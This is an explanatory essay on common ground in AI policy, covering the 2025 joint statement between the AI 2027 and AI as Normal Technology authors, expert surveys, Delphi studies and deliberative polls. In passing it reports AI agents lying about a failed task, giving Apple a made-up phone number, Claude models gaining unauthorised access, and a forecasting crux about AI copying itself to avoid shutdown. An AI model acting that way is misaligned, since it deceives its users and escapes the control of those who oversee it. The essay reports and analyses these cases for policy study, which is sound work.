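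In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter post *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why attempts to combine the two forecasts kept failing. Each forecast rests on a complete account of how technology changes society, so taking half of each risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The AI 2027 team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, and considered the lack of an answer a flaw. The pair thought the question made sense only to people who already expected a transformation. They also suggested that their own view was the middle ground, because comparing AI to electricity would be seen as skepticism only in Silicon Valley.

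They also had doubts about compromise on policy. In their original essay they argued that a measure suited to one future can be harmful in the other. Releasing models with open weights keeps power from concentrating and gives defenders better tools, but it could also release an uncontrollable system that no one could recall. Licensing has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. But measures such as transparency help in either future, so neither side has to give anything up to support them. Looking for such measures is close to Sunstein's advice to seek agreement on particulars. In September they wrote that common ground in policy mattered more to them than agreement in beliefs.

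The AI Futures Project disputed part of this account, saying its members did not want to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone. But they thought many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals resembled their own, and called the two men "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### How they wrote the statement

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For two days they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

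Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on what appears to be the same workshop, a closed meeting about AI that does AI research. Participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other a slower climb that levels off. One way to understand the difference is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does a fraction f of the research s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

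1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster, because people would still do the remaining 20% at the old speed. People who expect an explosion think the automated share will keep rising toward 100%, while those who expect a plateau think that some tasks will stay hard to automate or that new tasks for people will keep appearing. While the automated share is still modest, both groups can expect much the same next few years, which may be why the search for near-term disagreements failed.

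Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it several times until it stated their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on November 12 on the blog of Asterisk magazine. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen took part for the AI 2027 team. All the participants still held their original views of the long run and recorded several remaining differences in footnotes.

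### The shared forecasts, a year later

Five of the statement's eleven points are forecasts. They depend on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the authors used to mean systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do almost everything faster and cheaper.

| Shared forecast | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. It will spread gradually and speed up research, but not dramatically. | The AI 2027 authors think AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. |
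| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. | Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it, and think it would need long experience in the real world. |
| AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, or standard tests, and possibly on all the leading ones by 2027 or 2028. | They disagree about how much high scores reveal about real work. |
| AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year. | Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a much longer wait. |
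| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | The AI 2027 authors think it will soon matter more than any earlier technology. |

The benchmark forecast is on course. The authors named Humanity's Last Exam as one test. The best model scored 8% on it in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2%, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The forecast about errands is harder to judge. A footnote in the joint statement gives the example of an AI that fails to book a flight and then lies about it. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a harder errand, building a simple iPhone app and getting it into Apple's store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person, but it gave Apple a made-up phone number. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues,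 November 2026) tested reliability more directly, with questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. This inconsistency is the weakness the footnote describes, though the questions were chosen from those that some model had already failed.

Two of the joint statement's other forecasts have fared worse. The statement said that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work alone for long periods. In November 2026 METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. The statement also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers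 that mathematicians had tried to settle since 1859. Someone could defend the forecast by stressing "independently" or by denying that mathematics is a science, but few readers in 2025 would have expected it to need either defense.

Both teams signed these forecasts, but where the forecasts were wrong, events were closer to what *AI 2027* predicted. Still, the *AI 2027* team estimated that events had moved only about 65% as fast as its scenario, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts. The team also estimated that the boost AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what it had predicted by that point, though a commenter objected that nobody can observe this boost directly.

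Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence for their view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half the money and wrote papers that the original researchers firmly rejected. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. Kapoor and Narayanan had also already argued publicly for the view that this result supports.

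Narayanan and Kapoor don't think faster progress refutes their view, because they claim that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly. This is consistent, but it makes their view hard to test. Toner and colleagues found the same problem on both sides. People who expected an explosion could dismiss a bottleneck as temporary, and people who expected a plateau could say that AI had automated only the easy parts.

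### The practices

The other six points concern policy. One of them, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, is a judgment rather than a practice, but an accelerationist would welcome the AI 2027 authors' agreement with it. The authors added that they weren't recommending "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

The two teams agreed that nobody should rely on alignment, the training of AI to behave as people intend, as the last or only defense. They also agreed that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Their reasons differed. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment has limits, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They would rather improve email filters, limit what systems can access and install automatic shutoffs. The AI Futures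 Project values such controls while AI is near human level but expects them to fail against something much more capable. Its members compared them to browsing over a secure connection when Israel's intelligence service is after you. For now, both arguments support using several layers of defense. If strong AGI arrived, the AI Futures Project would consider solving alignment essential, and Narayanan and Kapoor might not.

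As it stands, this practice is also hard to check, because a company could agree that its model was "possibly misaligned" and still grant it every permission.

The next point has a similar problem. Its heading rules out AI making "important decisions" or controlling critical systems, but the text below mentions only autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors said it might make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once developers had rigorously shown that a system was aligned or under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, but they accept narrow automation even in nuclear reactors, where some responses must be faster than a person can manage. The joint statement should have defined where such automation ends and "autonomous control"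 begins.

The rule fits AI companies' current conduct only loosely. At the CSET workshop, people described models that filter training data and grade other models' answers on a huge scale, and an employee who used AI to generate about a thousand training environments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded without help in 79% of the training-run monitoring jobs they were given. This is closer to AI running a technology company than anything the authors could have seen in 2025, though people still assign the jobs. The rule also covers only what people allow, so it doesn't address access that a model gains without permission, as Anthropic's Claude models did in the incidents the company reported in July 2026.

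The statement is more concrete on transparency. It calls for a legal requirement that frontier developers disclose their safety measures. It also calls for independent audits of models during and at the end of training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, detailed reports on why a developer believes its system is safe, and safe harbors, which protect outside researchers from punishment for testing a company's models. This goes beyond Kokotajlo's earlier proposal with Ball, which included no audits. But the statement doesn't specify who would choose the auditors or whether a bad result should stop a release.

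AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology also agree that governments need technical staff who can follow the industry and test models, especially where national security is at stake. Governments would help, too, when someone other than the AI company is best placed to defend against a risk. If AI makes it easier to find flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals have to fix them.

The last point concerns a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so fast that a company's internal capabilities leap ahead before anyone outside knows. *AI 2027* treats an explosion as likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to prevent one, but a footnote quotes them admitting that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Both sides wanted the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and test results. In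 January 2026, Toner and colleagues noted that the new disclosure laws didn't focus on automated AI research, and suggested that companies reveal, among other things, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. OpenAI's November figures are roughly this kind of disclosure, but the company chose what to measure and could stop publishing at any time. In August 2026, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still described public disclosure about AI development as minimal.

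### Do the practices hold in any future?

The authors presented their policy proposals as sensible however fast AI advances, and so far the failed forecasts haven't undermined those proposals. An auditor is at least as useful when models can do a day's work alone, and the faster a company's models improve, the more the public misses if it hears nothing until release. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like the earlier illustration because they think nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong, so they could support audits without estimating that probability.

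Neither team gave up much, however. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, legal protection for researchers and more expertise in government. The AI Futures Project had listed several of the same measures. Companies would bear nearly all the burden, and no company signed the statement.

The limits of the agreement became clearer in May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still supported transparency, auditing and safe harbors, and complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. But they opposed letting the government decide which models a company may release. They argued that such controls restrict people who have done no harm because of what someone else might do, and would give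 only a few months before others had equally capable models. They were less critical of a rumored plan for companies to voluntarily let the government test models before release, which might give defenders time to prepare. Their view allows for audits that inform people, but probably not for audits that can block a release. The joint statement didn't say whether audits should have that power.

### Pace or forecasts?

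Narayanan and Kapoor are not accelerationists in Andreessen's sense, because they don't value speed for its own sake. They say society doesn't have to choose between regulating AI and letting it spread, and they want taxes on AI companies to help pay for journalism and the arts. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. However, they oppose licensing and limits on open models, and they believe that restricting AI could make catastrophes more likely, which accelerationists also argue. The two teams disagree mainly about what will happen, and only partly about how fast companies should develop AI.

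The statement is therefore weak evidence about what Andreessen or the backers of Leading the Future would accept. But it does show that people can oppose government control over releases, doubt that superintelligence is even a coherent idea, and still want the law to require disclosure and independent audits. Accelerationists are therefore wrong if they say that only believers in doom want such rules.

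The two teams ended the statement by promising to keep working together on ways to tell which future was arriving. By December 2026 they did not appear to have published anything else together. Larsen helped write the CSET report, which adapted two of its charts from Kapoor's. The tests with the iPhone app and the unpublished papers are attempts at the kind of measurement the two teams had promised. Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who had helped organize the CSET workshop, worked on both, but none of the AI 2027 authors did.

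## Surveys and structured debates among experts

The joint statement of 2025 recorded the views of a few people who were on good enough terms to write together. Researchers have mostly used three methods to find out how far such agreement extends. Some ask experts to rate a list of practices. Others run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. A few organize an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together what evidence would change their minds.

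### Fifty practices in 2023

The simplest of these methods is a survey of practices. Researchers collect proposals, reduce each to a sentence and ask people how strongly they agree with it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues did this a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). They wrote fifty statements beginning "AGI labs should", based on companies' existing and planned practices and on researchers' proposals. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered, taking a median of 11 minutes.

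Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average answer was 1.39. Seven practices each had the support of 98% of respondents, or all but one person: testing models for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks before release, commissioning third-party audits, hiring outsiders to attack the model, restricting its use, monitoring its use, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. Even the five most disputed practices had more supporters than opponents.

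| Proposed practice | Mean score | Share who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Don't release a model much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 16.2% |
| Let researchers from other companies examine a model before release | 0.7 | 15.4% |
| Don't open-source a powerful model without showing that this is safe enough | 1.3 | 13.7% |
| Treat a significant update like a new model | 1.1 | 13.7% |
| Notify other companies before release | 0.4 | 13.2% |

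The practice with the most opponents is also one of the most direct limits on the pace of AI development, although only six people (16.2%) opposed it. A pause had much more support, with a mean score of 1.6. But the statement was that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and each respondent could decide what was sufficient.

Company employees agreed with the fifty practices more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). They were less supportive of pausing and of notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5 for notification). Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 25 people from companies and 13 from universities, only a very large difference would have been significant.

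Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. They considered this useful because others could work out the details of popular practices later. They did not ask respondents for their reasons or specify when companies should start. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, and they spoke for themselves, not their employers. Nearly everyone in the survey endorsed audits, but two years later State Senator Scott Wiener dropped them from California's SB 53.

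### What later surveys asked

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, improved on this design by asking for reasons and naming the risks. Their 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of harm: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Depending on the harm, 70% to 91% thought incident reporting would work, and 62% to 87% thought independent audits before release would. Between 51% and 78% thought it would work to have a third party set red lines that, if crossed, would immediately stop development or release.

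Those figures measure whether respondents believe a practice works, and someone can believe that a halt would reduce risk and still oppose it. The results also rest on the assumption that the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it. Many accelerationists object to regulation because they doubt that regulators can oversee such measures competently.

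Surveys from 2025 and 2026 have rarely asked people to judge specific practices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel when a major government would restrict the release of a model, but a person can expect a restriction without wanting it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up, a view that doesn't commit them to any remedy.

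*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 experts. Those at frontier developers regularly discussed AI that improves itself, while academics were skeptical of it. Yet the interviewees tended to doubt that red lines would work and to prefer transparency. This resembles the agreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, but the interviewees had not negotiated a text. However, a program for training AI safety researchers paid for the study, and 25 interviews can't show how common a view is.

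### The Delphi method

A Delphi survey gives people a chance to change their answers. It usually has four steps:

1. Each expert rates a set of items alone and writes down reasons.
2. The organizers send everyone the spread of ratings and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts keep or revise their ratings.
4. After two or three rounds, the organizers apply a rule for what counts as consensus.

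Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. Repetition removes disagreements that came from misreading a question, so the remaining ones are more likely to be real.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025, and 214 finished. The experts rated 24 risks and how responsible different groups were for addressing them. Consensus on responsibility required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to equal the median. By this strict rule, the experts agreed for most risks that the developers of general-purpose AI were highly or primarily responsible. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high.

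Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts what the responsible parties should do. Trump's former adviser David Sacks, who told AI companies to slow themselves down without Washington's help, could agree that developers are responsible. The experts judged how much "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures would reduce each risk, but the researchers described these measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different ones.

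A variant called the Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements rather than reduce them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used it in mid-2024 to study European AI policy, and theirs is probably the Delphi study most relevant to specific practices. They asked experts to rate separately how desirable and how likely a policy was. The experts favored giving citizens more say, for example, but thought it unlikely. They broadly agreed that enforcement would matter more to the future of AI regulation than the technical details of the law.

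An advocate and an opponent of strict rules could both accept that conclusion, so it shows little about which rules they would agree on. The study was also small. Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part, including two from industry in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues let new people join halfway and did not send participants the first round's full results, so they could not observe whether reading other people's reasons changed anyone's mind.

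### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree first show that they can state each other's views fairly. Then they agree in advance on what evidence would move each side toward the other, often with a neutral moderator. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) describes a collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. Eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics" debated whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

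The participants debated for eight weeks on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They and the organizers listed about 250 possible cruxes, which were events that might change someone's estimate, mostly before 2030. The organizers picked 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer study.

To find out how much a crux matters, suppose a person thinks an event has probability q. If it happens, the person will estimate the risk of catastrophe at a, and if it doesn't, at b. Today's estimate should then be

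q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Rosenberg and colleagues gave the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event. The person's estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by probability, these average to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). The event would change this person's mind a great deal, but it probably won't happen. A good crux is both likely enough and important enough to matter.

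The two groups' estimates hardly changed. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to regulators and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

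The participants learned what they disagreed about. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave fairly close median probabilities of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, and it trusted long chains of argument more than the skeptics did.

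One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another agreed, but replied that an argument is probably weak if it fails to move people chosen for their forecasting record. Both points seem right, but neither settles who is correct about AI. The design was also lopsided, because the organizers gave the skeptics reading on AI risk and sessions with experts who worked on it. The project therefore mostly tested whether skeptics would become worried.

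Nobody asked the participants to vote on practices, but one skeptic wrote that a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The final medians of 0.12% and 20% happen to be close to the made-up probabilities in the earlier illustration, where the doubtful person rejected anything that took much time. This skeptic evidently considered the loss much larger than it was in the illustration. Both groups also cared about tests for dangerous capabilities, because the skeptics wanted to see a demonstration before they worried, so each side has its own reason to support such tests.

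### Who was missing

None of these researchers recruited participants for their support of faster AI development. The skeptics in the collaboration were included because they thought a catastrophe unlikely, and several of them called themselves concerned about AI. Of the 51 people in the 2023 survey, 33 let Schuett and colleagues publish their names. Eleven of those 33 worked at Google DeepMind and two at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. None was a prominent accelerationist, though one could have been among the 18 who were not named.

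Accelerationists are underrepresented in these surveys mainly because of how researchers choose experts. Schuett and colleagues looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, and admitted that they had probably favored people they knew. Saeri and colleagues defined an expert as someone with knowledge of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI, and warned that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than others. A venture capitalist who considers the harms exaggerated would be unlikely to volunteer. Only six of Uuk and colleagues' experts (7.9%) came from industry.

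Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of safety advocates support a practice and only 10% of accelerationists do. A sample of 45 advocates and 6 accelerationists would show 85% support, the same as the average practice received in 2023. With equal numbers from each camp, support would be about 53%. A high average is therefore compatible with an almost complete split between the camps, and none of these surveys can rule one out.

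Selection also affects which measures a survey asks about. Uuk and colleagues cut their list of measures from 37 to 27 with the help of a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group. An accelerationist might have added a measure to the list, such as an expiry date for every new rule.

### Do people misjudge their own side?

Public argument may make the camps look further apart than they are, even if surveys overstate their agreement. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas warned of pluralistic ignorance, in which people who privately disagree with their group stay silent because each thinks they are the only one. The group then looks more united than it is, even to its own members. They wrote mainly about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, but thought the lesson also applied to accelerationists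 and their opponents. They recommended becoming a "surprising validator", someone who openly says when the other side is right. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo did roughly this in their article on transparency.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Bristow and colleagues showed that views on AI are too varied to fit two camps, but not that people misjudge their own camp. Testing that would require asking people both what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think, then comparing the answers. None of the surveys described here appears to have done this.

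There is some indirect evidence. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 experts. The researchers expected them to divide between technical fixes and regulation, but most thought that each approach could work and differed over which should come first. The researchers had overestimated the division, but they were observers, and they treated the finding as a hypothesis. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence. If so, when people change their minds without saying so, their colleagues miss that signal.

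People also keep quiet for other reasons. Politicians who want money from Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political network, have reason to hide their doubts even if they know their colleagues share them.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would recruit equal numbers from both camps, sorting people by whether they want AI development slowed or sped up, not by profession or how likely they think catastrophe is. People from both camps would write the list of practices together.

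The survey would need to give each practice a threshold, a deadline and a penalty. "Companies should commission audits" could become "A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor before release or pay $1 million." A randomly chosen half of each camp could see a version in which release must wait 30 days for the audit result. A drop in accelerationists' support for that version would show how much the delay reduces agreement.

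Participants would vote on each practice first and give their reasons separately. The camps agree on a practice if their votes match, but their reasons help predict whether the agreement will last. For example, if accelerationists backed an audit only to protect models from Chinese spies, their support might vanish once audits covered other dangers. Participants would also guess how their own camp had voted, to test for pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. The researchers would report each camp's support separately and judge a practice by the lower of the two figures, because an average can hide one camp's opposition.

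As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run such a study. Its parts exist separately in Schuett and colleagues' list of practices, the Forecasting Research Institute's matched groups, and the Policy Delphi's separate questions about what is desirable and what is likely. The CSET workshop brought together people with opposing forecasts but did not poll them on a list of practices. Saeri and colleagues suggested a Delphi study of remedies and an adversarial collaboration as next steps.

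Recruitment would be the hardest part. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and a busy investor who suspects the result will be used to justify regulation has little reason to take part. But hard-to-reach groups do sometimes answer surveys. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed American security officials and experts, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute had struggled to recruit. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included retired generals and serving officials. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI was already at or above the level they considered acceptable.

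## Deliberative polls and other citizen deliberation on AI

Expert surveys miss accelerationists mainly because researchers recruit people who study AI's harms. A representative sample of the public should include people who want AI to go faster, but many citizens know little about the subject. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 31% of adults had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Several groups have therefore given ordinary people information, and sometimes time for discussion, before asking what they want.

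### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. Organizers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies. It has six steps:

1. Organizers draw a sample that resembles the population, and everyone in it answers a first questionnaire.
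2. They set some people aside as a control group, which only answers questionnaires.
3. The others read or watch a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it beforehand.
4. They discuss the proposals in small moderated groups and write questions for experts.
5. Experts who disagree with each other answer those questions in front of everyone.
6. Both the participants and the control group answer a second questionnaire.

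The control group matters because people's opinions may change over those weeks anyway. The effect of taking part is the participants' average change minus the control group's. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), American participants considered whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role. Support for refusing rose from 43% to 58%, and the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.58. But the control group's rating rose by 0.30 without any discussion, and the difference of 0.28 was too small to rule out chance.

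The sample was partly self-selected. For the American part of that poll, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,082 members of its online panel, of whom 1,357 were interested in taking part. It invited 968 of them, and 393 completed the process. YouGov could correct for age or education, but not for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. However, the control group came from the same pool of interested people.

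### The Stanford forums

Fishkin's lab ran polls on AI with Meta every year from 2023 to 2025. The first had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 people in the control groups, and covered 38 proposals about chatbots. The second, in October 2024, had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. These participants favored agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control what the agents keep.

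The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran two more polls in November 2025. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for one on AI agents, which had 503 participants in the United States and India. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless a person had to approve the final step. The other poll, with 319 American participants, was about AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Its results were published in June (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026), making it the latest of these polls with detailed figures.

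| Proposal (American participants) | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots, 2023** | | |
| Use a person's past conversations, even without telling them | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| Use them if the person knows and can view and delete them | 67.3% | 78.0% |
| Be as humanlike as possible, even if the user isn't informed | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| **AI glasses, 2025** | | |
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% |
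| The wearer controls when they process and capture | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| In public, people decide for themselves how to use them | 59.2% | 67.9% |
| In public, governments decide | 31.6% | 38.9% |
| In public, companies decide | 22.7% | 23.9% |
| In public, there are no rules | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| At work or school, the workplace or school decides | 62.7% | 80.4% |

Support for government rules on AI wearables in public rose by seven points, but opposition fell by only two, and the average rating barely changed. The share with no opinion dropped from 11% to 3%. Support for having no rules fell much more clearly. After the discussion, Americans opposed having no rules but were still more opposed than favorable to governments writing them. Indian participants slightly preferred governments to set the rules in public, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy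 Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*.

Few of the changes in 2023 were clearly due to deliberation. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 questions in each country and found statistically significant differences on four in the United States, seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two per country. Chang and colleagues argued that the unchanged opinions are also worth knowing, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That's reasonable, although an ordinary poll would have found much the same opinions for less money.

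Most of these questions concern product design, so they reveal little about audits or safety frameworks. Another of the lab's polls dealt more directly with legislation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. They also discussed the legal duties of companies that develop and use such systems. However, the law covers hiring, housing and healthcare, not how fast frontier developers build new models.

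### Policy simulations at the University of Maryland

The Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method, which it calls a policymaking simulation. Each respondent works alone online for about 20 minutes. They read a briefing, rate arguments for and against a proposal, and then say how acceptable it is and whether they favor it. Experts from each side of the debate review the text in advance.

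One proposal in the 2025 survey of 1,202 adults would require new AI programs to pass a test before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an approved third party would run the test, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, and majorities found all ten convincing. The most popular opposing argument, that federal bureaucrats might build their own biases into the tests, convinced 69%. About 60% were convinced that such caution would hurt innovation and raise prices, but 79% still favored the proposal.

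The table gives Republican and Democratic support for each proposal. The 2025 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The 2026 figures come from its *Common Ground 2026*, which reports a national survey of 2,509 adults conducted that February.

| Proposal | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
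|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI before using it for important decisions | 84% | 81% | 78% | 82% |
| Let the government audit such AI once it is in use | 82% | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| Disclose training data to the government on request | 77% | 76% | – | – |
| Label deepfakes | 83% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 75% | 77% | 81% | 82% |
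| Create a federal agency to oversee AI | – | – | 79% | 85% |
| Seek a treaty to regulate large-scale AI | – | – | 78% | 82% |

The researchers repeated the 2026 questions in May and June with 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Majorities in both parties supported every proposal everywhere, and the lowest support in either party was 59%.

These numbers are unusually high for American politics. In 2025 Republicans were slightly more favorable to testing than Democrats, even though the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended against regulation weeks earlier. Republican support for audits then fell by nine points in about six months, but nearly three-quarters of Republicans still favored them.

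Some of the support is lukewarm. Respondents rated each proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". In 2025, 63% of independents favored testing, but only 52% rated it above 5.

The testing and audit proposals apply to programs that make decisions about individuals, so they wouldn't necessarily cover a frontier developer's newest general-purpose model, but the treaty on large-scale AI would. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) described an earlier version of the treaty proposal, in which an international body would oversee all large-scale AI projects, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Such a body could slow development, so Republican support for a treaty is notable, but "regulate" could mean anything from registration to a moratorium.

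### How Polis finds shared statements

A survey can only measure support for proposals that its organizers thought of. Polis, an open-source program for large online discussions, lets participants write the proposals. Each person submits short statements and votes on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which prevents most quarrels. The software then groups people who tend to vote alike, without information about their party or profession.

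To find statements that different groups share, Polis estimates each group's level of agreement as

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results across groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. If one person has voted and agreed, the estimate is 2/3 and not 100%. Multiplication means that one group's rejection drags the whole score down, however enthusiastic the other group is.

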